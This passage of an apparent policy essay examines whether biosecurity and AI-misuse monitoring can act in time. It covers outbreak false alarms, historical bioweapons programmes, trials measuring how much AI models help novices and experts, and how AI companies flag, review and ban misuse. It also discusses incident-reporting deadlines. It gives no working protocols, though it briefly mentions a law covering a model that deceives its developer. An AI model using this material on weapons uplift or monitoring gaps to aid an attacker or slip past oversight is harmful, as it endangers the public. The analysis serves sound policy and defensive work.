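False alarms are a harder problem. Suppose 400 sites each test one sample a week, and one test in a thousand gives a false alarm. The system would produce about 21 false alarms a year. If a real emergency came once in ten years, officials would see roughly 200 false alarms for each real one and might well stop taking alarms seriously. Requiring a second positive result from the same site a week later would reduce false alarms to about one in 50 years if the errors were independent. But it would delay real alarms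 by a week, during which a fast outbreak could double in size or grow even more.

The sensible compromise is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A first alarm could prompt a repeat test within a day, which is cheap and harms nobody if the alarm is false, while closing schools would require much stronger evidence. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues similarly recommend deciding beforehand which responses are available at each level of confidence. They would also require a person to review any anomaly that software flags before officials make a consequential decision.

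Some people will object to the monitoring on privacy grounds. Sewage samples normally combine material from a whole community, but sequencing can pick up human DNA, and sampling a single building is more intrusive than sampling a city. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would require laboratories to remove human sequences and would bar unrelated uses of the data, such as insurance decisions or ordinary law enforcement, unless a statute explicitly allowed them. They consider these protections necessary in practice because towns that distrust the system will refuse to take part.

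Outbreak detection helps least against a disease that does not spread from person to person, because there is no transmission to interrupt. Faster diagnosis can still help doctors treat people who have already been exposed, and can prevent further exposure if the source is still present. But most of the harm may already be unavoidable by the time anyone notices the outbreak, so the case for stopping the attack beforehand is much stronger for these threats.

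## How long preparation takes and how much AI shortens it

Stopping an attack beforehand requires enough time between the attacker's first observable act and the attack. Evidence on how long that might be comes from the history of known biological weapons programmes and from a handful of trials comparing people working with and without AI models. Neither source measures preparation time directly. The history gives the total lifetimes of programmes, and the trials mostly measure how many people succeed at a task rather than how fast they do it.

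### Known programmes and their warnings

The best-documented programmes lasted for years, and outsiders suspected the two run by states well before they ended.

| Programme | Overall duration | What outsiders noticed | What came of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union (Biopreparat) | About two decades, from the early 1970s to the early 1990s, within a programme that began much earlier | Western governments suspected a violation after the Sverdlovsk outbreak of 1979, and a defector described the scale of the work in 1989 | Moscow denied having an offensive programme until 1992 |
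| Iraq | About six years, from 1985 to 1991, after an earlier attempt in the 1970s | Several governments suspected a programme before the 1991 Gulf War | They vaccinated some of their troops, and UN inspectors obtained an admission in 1995 |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group | About five years, from 1990 to 1995 | Neighbours complained of smells from one of its buildings in 1993, but nobody recognised the biological work | Investigators learned of it after mass arrests in 1995 |

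The Soviet programme continued for more than ten years after Sverdlovsk. Other governments had a warning but no response that could stop a nuclear-armed state.

Aum Shinrikyo provides a closer example of a race against time, though with a chemical weapon. On 1 January 1995, a national newspaper reported chemical traces of a nerve agent near the group's main compound. Police planned a raid for 22 March, but the group attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March. People had therefore recognised the concern at least 78 days before the attack, but the raid was planned for 80 days after the newspaper report, two days too late.

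Smaller attacks gave no useful warning. In Oregon in 1984, members of a religious commune made 751 people ill, and officials did not establish until the following year that it was deliberate. Nobody prevented the 2001 letter attacks either. In these cases, governments noticed state programmes but could not stop them, and mostly failed to notice the biological work of small groups and individuals until afterwards. Five cases are too few to rely on, but they fit the earlier point that a person working alone leaves little for police to find.

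### Why these durations are not conversion times

Unlike nuclear conversion times, the durations in the table have no fixed start or end. They start with a decision that historians date only roughly, and they end because of a war, a change of government or a police raid. Aum Shinrikyo's five years, for example, ran until the police stopped the group, so they don't show how long it needed.

The totals also include organisational delays, such as time spent recruiting staff, raising money, changing plans and recovering from setbacks. The IAEA excludes these delays from its conversion times, but nobody can confidently subtract them from a historical total. Even a precise total would not show how much time remained after the first observable act.

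The known cases probably overstate how long preparation takes, because they exclude the efforts that nobody discovered. Suppose that half of all efforts take 10 units of time and half take 40, and that each effort has a 5 per cent chance of discovery in every unit. Historians would then know about 40 per cent of the short efforts and 87 per cent of the long ones. The known cases would average about 30.5 units, although the true average is 25. For a timeliness goal, overestimating preparation time is more dangerous than underestimating it.

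All of these programmes are also older than today's AI models. For evidence on what AI changes, it is necessary to turn to experiments.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest experiment so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Earlier public trials of hands-on laboratory work had involved ten people or fewer, or had covered only short tasks.

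Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The laboratory had all the necessary equipment, but participants received no protocols and no teaching apart from safety training and a short course on using AI models. They had to work out which methods and materials they needed. Assessors then judged whether each sample met a set standard, without knowing which group it came from. The main measure was whether a participant finished all three core tasks, which used low-risk materials to stand in for more worrying work.

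Four people with models finished (5.2 per cent), compared with five with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). Two more successes in the first group would have given it the higher rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them.

The results surprised many people. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 40 per cent of the group with models to finish, against 19 per cent of the others. In a companion survey, biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted 27 and 12 per cent. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. It therefore provides decent evidence against a very large effect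 in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

On measures of partial progress, people who had the models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a larger share reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives a similar range of 0.69 to 2.4 for finishing the core tasks, and both ranges include the possibility that the models had no effect.

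Some of the participants' experience suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was the obstacle, and that no amount of written advice would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used models became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping.

But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another obstacle. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they compared participants' conversations with the models to the laboratory notebooks, concentrating on a part of the trial where people had to make the right choices at a computer before doing anything by hand. On the original count, 56 of the 60 people with models who got that far had chosen correctly, and 12 went on to succeed. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used choices that could have worked, so the success rate for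 the manual part may have been as high as 41 per cent rather than 21 per cent.

If the other 31 people had made workable choices and then succeeded at the same rate, the number of successes would have risen from 12 to about 25. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, wrong advice from the models may explain a good part of the disappointing result, and developers can fix wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and answer badly written questions better. They think a repeat of the trial could find greater uplift.

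No published laboratory trial of similar size seems to have tested those newer models, so the best laboratory evidence on novices comes from trials of models more than a year behind the ones people use now.

### A better chance is different from a shorter time

Hong and colleagues found that people with AI models succeeded at one of the five tasks about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. They found no significant difference in time for the other tasks or for the core tasks as a whole.

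The six-day difference is the trial's closest measure of speed, but it partly reflects how many people succeeded. The statistic behind it, the restricted mean survival time, counts anyone who never succeeds as having taken until the end of the trial. In a 40-day trial where everyone who succeeds does so on day 15, a group in which half succeed would average 27.5 days, and a group in which 70 per cent succeed would average 22.5. The second group would look five days faster although nobody in it worked faster. In the real task, 69 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, so the higher success rate probably accounts for at least some of the six days. Hong and colleagues treat their completion times as a rough sign of efficiency, since participants worked on several tasks at once.

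The people running a monitor need to know which of the two effects they face. The table below uses invented numbers for a group of people who each attempt something harmful. Recognising and stopping each person takes 30 units of time from their first observable act.

| | People able to succeed | Time from first observable act to attack | Stopped in time | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 4 | 40 units | 4 | 0 |
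| A model that only improves the chance of success | 8 | 40 units | 8 | 0 |
| A model that only shortens the work | 4 | 20 units | 0 | 4 |

A model that doubles the chance of success gives the monitor twice as many people to stop, and the same time in which to stop them. A model that halves the time defeats the monitor completely, without making a single extra person capable of an attack. (The example assumes that the monitor sees everyone and has enough staff for eight cases.)

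Clymer and colleagues' uplift model converts lost time into a lower chance of success, so it doesn't help someone decide how quickly to investigate a suspicious account.

A trial with a fixed end date cannot fully distinguish between AI helping people work faster and AI helping more of them finish at all. If 10 per cent of a group finishes within eight weeks instead of 5 per cent, either effect could explain the difference. To tell them apart, researchers would have to let the slow participants continue until they finished or gave up. That could take a long time, since only nine people finished the core tasks in eight weeks.

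### Work at a computer

The results are very different for tasks that require no lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on difficult biology problems at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those limited to the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the eight problem sets, and novices with AI models outscored the experts on three of those four.

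The trial was smaller than Hong and colleagues' and was designed differently. Ten people without a scientific background worked through the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, who had studied science or engineering and could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with models or without. The participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. The comparison with experts is also somewhat unfair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

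None of this is likely to explain away a fourfold difference. But accuracy on a set problem is an even less direct measure of preparation time than completion of a laboratory task, because getting four times as many answers right does not necessarily mean finishing anything four times as quickly.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. Presumably the novices sometimes ignored good answers or asked poor questions. Uplift could therefore grow as people get better at using models, even if the models stayed the same.

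A comparison between biology and cybersecurity in SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains the gap between the two trials. An AI model can find and exploit a software weakness entirely on a computer, but in biology someone has to obtain materials and do physical work. SecureBio therefore expects dangerous uplift to appear gradually, with no clear threshold. If this is right, there may be no single moment when a government learns that its monitoring has become too slow.

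### Experts and developers' own assessments

Trained biologists are also a concern, and may gain more than novices from the same model because they can spot bad advice and ask better questions. Developers have begun to test this, but so far only on written plans, not in laboratories.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it compared plans by biologists with doctorates who had either a model or only the internet. On a scale from 0 to 1, plans averaged 0.64 for those with a model and 0.37 for those with only the internet. The graders judged none of the plans fully workable. As with Zhang and colleagues' novices, this is a large difference in the quality of written work.

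Anthropic uses tests like these to judge whether its models cross two thresholds. CB-1 covers help with making existing chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model above CB-1 but below CB-2, because its weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts.

Anthropic has become less sure about the second threshold over the year. In June, it called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 again put the model below CB-2, with some uncertainty. The company reached the same decision about Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that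 the publicly available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rare time estimate from the Mythos 5.2 system card. Teams used the model on two difficult research problems, only one of them in biology. Graders estimated that producing the same reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Most participants (13 of 16 on one problem and 14 of 16 on the other) believed they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model.

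The graders' estimate of 15 working days is 120 hours at eight hours a day, or 7.5 times as long as 16 hours. This ratio does not show that AI makes biological work 7.5 times as fast, because no second group did the work unaided to check the estimate, and the estimate covers only writing a research report. No report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model mainly saved time on plans that probably would not have worked. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

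The increase in the graders' estimate may be more informative than the estimate itself. It rose by almost 80 per cent between two models that Anthropic released less than two months apart. Some of this may be chance, since the teams were small. If most of it is real, any figure for the time that AI saves could be badly out of date within months.

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI developers closely, agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably does not cross CB-2, but he complains that Anthropic has not explained what higher number would have changed its mind. He also doubts that this kind of test would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. The public descriptions of both thresholds create a further difficulty for monitoring, because they cover the kind of weapon a model could help with but give no amount of time. Even if a model clearly crossed CB-2, a company would not know from that how much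 faster it had to respond.

### Does laboratory work keep its own pace?

People who think AI will shorten preparation only a little argue that a model's advice doesn't make organisms grow, deliveries arrive or experiments finish any sooner. If physical work takes up most of the time, faster planning saves little.

How much it saves depends on the share of preparation that consists of planning and troubleshooting. If that share is f, and a model makes this part k times as fast, then:

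new preparation time = old preparation time × (1 − f + f/k)

The table gives the reduction for three invented shares.

| Share spent on planning and troubleshooting | Reduction if a model makes that part five times as fast | Reduction if that part takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 80% |

Even a perfect assistant could shorten preparation by no more than a fifth in the top row, while an imperfect one would cut it by almost two-thirds in the bottom row. None of the trials shows which row is closest to the truth, and the answer surely differs between a beginner and an expert. The formula also assumes that planning and physical work never overlap, so AI would save less time for someone who plans the next step while waiting for an experiment to finish.

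The other side of the argument is that a fixed pace for each experiment does not mean a fixed pace for the whole project. Much laboratory work consists of trying something, seeing it fail and trying again. If an attempt takes c units of time and succeeds with probability p, the average time until the first success is:

average time = c / p

If each attempt takes 10 units of time and has a one-in-four chance of success, succeeding takes 40 units on average. If better advice raises the chance to one in two, the average falls to 20, even though each attempt still takes 10. This seems to me the stronger argument in principle, and Hong and colleagues have a little evidence for it, since people with models needed fewer attempts at one of their tasks.

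It is less clear whether current models give advice that good. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that ordinary laboratory work often involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built from published figures may miss. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, tested something close to troubleshooting. They took 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked what the laboratory should do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 40 per cent of the marking criteria.

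The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could often supply such a hint and a novice usually could not, which is another reason to expect experts to gain more. (The marking followed what each laboratory had actually decided, so an agent with a different but sensible idea could lose marks.)

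Automation could eventually weaken the argument from physical work too. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment, so the person making the request needs less practical skill. But people built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, and stepped in when equipment failed. Turner notes that the work does not establish whether novices could do anything dangerous with such a system, or how much it would help them.

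The dispute affects monitors differently depending on which stage of preparation they can see. Suppose preparation takes 100 units of time, with the first 50 spent planning with a hosted model and the last 50 on physical work. If a newer model cuts the planning to 10 units, a company that could recognise the first request as suspicious has 60 units left instead of 100. A supplier who sees only an order placed at the start of the physical work has 50 units left in both cases. So if AI speeds up planning but not laboratory work, AI companies lose warning time and monitors of physical materials do not.

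### How firmly a timeliness goal could rest on this

A timeliness goal has to allow for people who are faster than average, and trials are worst at measuring them. Suppose nobody in a group of 77, the size of Hong and colleagues' group with models, had finished by a certain date. By a standard statistical rule, if none of n people does something, the true share who would do it could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For 77 people, that is 3.9 per cent, or one in 26. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 participants with models, none of whom finished by that date.

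Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, described it in an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. That is about $12,400 per participant, so a trial with 3,000 participants would cost about $37 million at the same rate. The actual cost would probably be lower because, according to Righetti, most of the costs are fixed. He considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

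Even 3,000 undergraduates would not represent the people a monitor is meant to detect. Real attackers would be self-selected and might be more determined or more skilled than volunteers paid by the hour. They could also work at any time, whereas participants were limited to fixed four-hour sessions. But Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory with its materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. Some of these differences would make real preparation faster than the trial suggests, and others slower. Righetti thinks nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

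The results also become outdated quickly. Four new leading models came out during the trial. Scores on SecureBio's index, which combines several biology tests, have kept rising across generations of models, even though refusals count against them. By contrast, the IAEA's conversion times have hardly needed revision, because the physical work of turning plutonium into metal parts doesn't change every few months.

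Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests developers use in between are reliable. He limits this proposal to releases a company can reverse, such as hosted models whose safeguards it can tighten later. For an open-weight model, a worrying result six months after release would come too late to restrict who has the model.

Planners could also assume the attacker's abilities, as the IAEA did, instead of measuring them. For plutonium, the remaining step is a physical process that experts can time, but biology has no agreed point at which only such a step remains. The more abilities planners assume, the shorter the remaining time, and the published evidence gives them no basis for choosing which abilities to assume.

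The evidence indicates that models help more with computer work than with lab work, probably help experts more than novices, and are improving, but it doesn't support an estimate in days or weeks. A government or company that set a timeliness goal for AI monitoring now would be making a policy choice, as the IAEA admitted of its own figures in the 1980s. It would have to revisit that choice whenever a new trial or a much more capable model appeared.

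## How quickly AI companies detect misuse and act on it

AI companies should be able to measure how long they take to notice and respond to misuse, even though the time an attacker needs is hard to measure. Every request to a hosted model has a timestamp, and so do any flag, reviewer's decision and ban that follow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could publish how long each step usually takes. As of late 2026 none of them seems to have done so, and the best evidence is a few durations Anthropic has mentioned in accounts of individual cases.

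### From a request to an arrest

Up to six steps lead from a revealing request to an arrest. Software flags the request or the account, a person reviews it, investigators work out what the user was doing, the company restricts the account, it tells the authorities, and the authorities act. Monitoring latency usually ends during review or investigation, and the later steps count as response time.

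OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the automatic stage in the most detail. A fast classifier picks out conversations on sensitive subjects, and a second model checks them and blocks high-risk answers. An account that crosses a risk threshold may then get a deeper automated review and, "in certain cases", a human one. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which mainly concerns violence, trained reviewers consider the flagged activity alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They refer a small number of serious cases for investigation. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* adds that the company reviews reports from outsiders.

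Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists similar stages, from detecting activity to sharing what the company has learned. The table shows the times the two companies give.

| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic flagging | Immediate for requests that its filters block; no figure for patterns across many requests | Immediate for answers that its monitor blocks; no figure for patterns |
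| Human review | No figure | No figure; aims to review outside reports "as quickly as possible" |
| Investigation | Ten days in a 2025 case; less than a month in a 2026 case | No figure |
| Account action | No typical figure | Aims to revoke access "immediately" after finding a bannable offence |
| Referral to authorities | No figure | No figure |
| Action by authorities | No figure | No figure |

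Google seems to have published no times for any stage.

The missing figures that matter most are for how long companies take to detect patterns of misuse. OpenAI is less worried about one bad answer getting through because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help. Anthropic's reasoning is similar. Safety then depends on how soon someone notices the repetition, and a filter that works in seconds does not show how long that takes.

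The stages can also overlap, so adding up their durations may overstate the delay. A company can suspend an account on the first day of an investigation and call the police on the second.

### The timing of Anthropic's biological cases

The five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report are the most relevant published evidence. The people involved are working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. The cases therefore show how a monitor performed, but not how long anyone needed to prepare an attack.

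| What happened | Published time | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A filter blocked a request, which led to an investigation | Block, investigation and bans all in May 2026 | When the people involved began using Claude |
| The operator banned in that case returned | Within days | How soon Anthropic noticed |
| Anthropic discovered a researcher's use of Claude | Several weeks of use | The first date, and what led to the discovery |
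| A user drafted a complete document | About an hour | When Anthropic found it |
| Anthropic banned the researchers in the last two cases | Bans in May 2026 | When the use began |
| Anthropic reviewed activity linked to certain state institutions | 30 days of activity | How long the review took, and whether it is regular |

Anthropic investigated the blocked request even though its filter had stopped the exchanges, and it issued bans in May, no more than 30 days after the block. That is within the one-month response that Clymer and colleagues assumed, and it looks like the best result. However, the operator was back within days, its customers continued to reach Claude, and Anthropic was still banning related accounts when it published the report. If response time is measured until an action limits the activity, it did not end with the May bans.

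The researcher who used Claude for several weeks exchanged thousands of messages with it. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical, so the delay probably made little difference. The delay would have mattered much more if Claude had been doing expert work.

The document was drafted in an hour, so a later review would have come too late to withhold the help. If a company reviewed an account once a day, the review would have about a 4 per cent chance of falling within a particular hour. Only a decision made before the model answered could have stopped the drafting, and the filter did not block it. But drafting a document does not complete an experiment, so there could still be time to act on what the document revealed.

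In the last two cases the filter mostly let the work proceed, as Anthropic had designed it to. One researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude. If the researcher wrote each report when it was due, they used Claude for at least three months, longer than any duration Anthropic states for these cases. Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules on where Claude is available, so the bans don't show that its biological monitoring would have caught these users.

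The 30-day review found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A single review doesn't establish an average delay between activity and the next review, but if Anthropic ran one every month, that delay would average 15 days, the same as for material under monthly nuclear inspections.

### Why these cases give no average

The cases don't show that Anthropic's usual monitoring latency is "several weeks", because the average leaves out anyone the monitor failed to notice, as in the arithmetic of periodic checks.

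Most of the start dates are missing too. Even if Anthropic published them, growth in the use of AI would make detection look faster than it is. Suppose the number of new misuse cases doubles every six months. The company detects half of them after one month and the other half after 13 months, so the true average is 7 months. The slow cases it detects today began 12 months earlier than the fast ones, when misuse was a quarter as common. They therefore make up only a fifth of today's detections:

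average among today's detections = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 13 = 3.4 months

A company could report this figure honestly and still understate its average delay by half.

Anthropic also chose which cases to publish. It describes them as the "most notable and novel" activity it has found and says they are not typical. A case might be notable because investigators caught it unusually early or because it ran unusually long, so the published cases could make detection look faster or slower than it usually is.

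In four of the five cases, Anthropic either discovered the activity or banned the accounts in May 2026. This might be a coincidence, or investigators might have made a special effort that month. If they did, how long each researcher went unnoticed would depend mostly on when Anthropic happened to look.

### The ten-day investigation in 2025

The clearest example of how long an investigation takes comes from cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that targeted about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent. During those ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

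The ten days began when Anthropic noticed the activity, so they don't include the time it went unnoticed. The campaign was also more conspicuous than a scientist asking a few questions a day, who looks much like any other user. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second.

Whether ten days is fast enough depends on the threat. In one of the cyberattacks in the September 2026 report, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft in hours, so a ten-day investigation would be far too slow to prevent it. If someone still had months of laboratory work to do, ten days would be only a small part of the remaining time. The investigation is therefore mildly encouraging for biology, provided that the company notices the person early and acts before the investigation ends.

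### When a company tells the police

A company can detect a dangerous user and ban them without preventing the harm. OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*, an opinion piece that cites CBS News, says that in 2025 OpenAI flagged and banned the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had decided that the case did not meet its standard for telling the police. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the community for not reporting the account. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack, but the delay that mattered came after OpenAI had flagged the account.

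OpenAI's standard for notifying the police is an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. OpenAI applies it flexibly, because a user may not mention a target, a method or a date. But imminence is a poor test for a biological plot. If preparation takes months, the danger is not yet imminent when the company first recognises it. A company that waited until it was would lose much of the time that its monitoring had gained for the police to act. For slow threats, it would make more sense to consider how credible and how severe the danger is.

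The company does not control the last stage, which is the authorities' response. The Aum Shinrikyo case suggests that authorities may act slowly even after a fast referral. Anthropic shared its findings from the blocked-request case with government authorities but has not described how they responded.

### Reporting deadlines

Several governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents. The deadlines apply late in the process, and mostly to harm that has already happened, so they do not settle how quickly a company must act.

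| Law | Deadline for the report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| European Union | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

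California's law, as published on the legal research site Counsel Stack, also requires developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law has the same rule. The EU's AI Act requires incident reporting for the most capable general-purpose models. Its accompanying code of practice sets the shortest deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and allows ten days to report a death.

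These deadlines are of limited use for biological monitoring because most of the incidents they cover involve actual harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident: model tampering or theft that leads to death or injury, a catastrophic risk that materialises, and loss of control that causes death or injury. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a fourth, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York uses almost the same list. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk, in part, as one of death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The causes it covers include expert-level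 help with a biological weapon.

A company that caught someone planning such an attack would therefore generally not have to report it under these provisions, because no harm would have occurred. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, since it also applies only to critical safety incidents. Other laws may require a report to the police, and a company can always make one voluntarily.

For incidents that do qualify, the reporting period starts only once the company knows about them. Suppose a company takes 60 days to discover an incident. The government could then learn of it as late as 75 days after it began under a 15-day deadline, or 63 days under New York's 72-hour deadline. The shorter deadline brings the report forward by 12 days, while halving the time to discovery would bring it forward by 30. Neither deadline limits how long a company can take to discover an incident.

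*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's 72-hour reporting limit a "marked departure" from California's law, but when the 72 hours start may matter as much as the length of the limit. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), they start once a company has a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot postpone its report by continuing to investigate until it is certain.

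Illinois has passed a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires large developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. This may be the law's most useful provision for timeliness, because an auditor could check how quickly a company handles warnings before anyone is harmed.

The published results will reveal little at first. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires California to produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027. New York's summaries begin a year later. Both states' summaries will be anonymised and aggregated, and neither law requires them to include detection times.

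### Agreeing in advance when to act

People also lose time arguing about whether a warning is serious. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, proposes that governments and companies decide beforehand which specific action to take for each observable trigger.

In 2023, the White House learned that a dangerous influenza had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed to look for sustained spread between people. Officials compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years and found no unexpected rise, so Panjabi advised waiting. Agreeing on that sign beforehand kept officials from dismissing a real emergency or escalating a false one.

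Panjabi thinks AI and biology lack this kind of preparation. On 6 October 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal monitoring and independent assessments. But it leaves companies largely free to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. Panjabi would watch for three things:

- A person without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement.
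- Someone orders a worrying AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory.
- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires.

The principle is sound and would shorten the delay caused by deliberation. It resembles Greenblatt's rule for when to restrict a service. But Panjabi's proposals for AI are less specific than the 2023 example. The proposed actions include testing models before release, tracing the output of biological design tools and expanding DNA screening. These are mostly standing measures that a government would need in order to notice the trigger. The proposals don't specify who must do what, or by when, once someone notices it.

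The triggers also concern what AI makes possible in general, but a company handling a suspicious account needs a more specific rule. For example, if two reviewers independently judge that a user wants help with a weapon, the rule might require the company to suspend the account within an hour and call a named police contact within a day. Such a rule can keep a flagged case from waiting for a meeting and give an auditor something to check, though it can't speed up the first flag.

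### Privacy, mistakes and workload

To notice a harmful pattern sooner, a company usually has to connect more conversations, keep them for longer and let software or staff examine them on weaker grounds for suspicion, and nearly all the people affected will be innocent.

Many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed that it scans conversations and may refer threats to the police, as Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism. OpenAI limits what reviewers can see and requires them to use secure systems and maintain confidentiality. These protections reduce the intrusion but don't remove it. Monitoring can also weaken safety, because users who distrust it may move to open-weight models.

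Mistakes are especially likely in biology. Volz reported in The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not tell whether the scientists' work was legitimate and chose to err on the side of caution. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, acknowledged that the company did not know whether one project was meant for weapons. But Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before publication, made a much stronger accusation than Anthropic did, describing the cases as examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names partly because identifying them could expose them to harm, which was wise given how much the two descriptions differ.

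Appeals can correct mistaken deactivations if someone examines them properly. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a recruiter for cybersecurity jobs complained of losing an account after pasting candidates' CVs into ChatGPT. The recruiter received a standard rejection and doubted that a person had read the appeal. The complaint is unconfirmed and does not concern biology, but a similar mistake is easy to imagine in any field with a technical vocabulary.

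Reviewers' workload can turn a small increase in flags into a long delay. Suppose software flags 1,000 conversations a day and each takes 15 minutes to review. A reviewer can handle 32 in an eight-hour day, so 32 reviewers can handle 1,024 and finish each day's flags on time. If the company makes its filter slightly more sensitive and the flags rise to 1,100, the backlog grows by 76 a day. After 100 days, 7,600 conversations are waiting:

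waiting time = 7,600 / 1,024 ≈ 7.4 days

A 10 per cent increase in flags would add a week to monitoring latency after a little over three months, even though the software's detection had improved. The company could hire three more reviewers, or review the most serious flags first and let the others wait. Asking the same staff to work faster would be worse, because they would presumably misjudge more people.

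Speed matters most for actions that a company can easily undo. OpenAI's options include extra monitoring, stricter blocking, limits on biological capabilities, suspension and a permanent ban. A company can justify a limit that lasts an afternoon on fairly weak evidence, because a mistake would only be a nuisance. A police referral needs a careful human decision, since a mistaken one can damage someone's career or bring officers to their door, but that decision can still be quick if trained staff are available at all hours. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a "coarse tool" in dual-use fields, and sends some legitimate users towards trusted access instead.

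### What companies could publish

An outsider cannot currently tell whether any of these companies would notice a biological plot in time. A few measurements would help a great deal:

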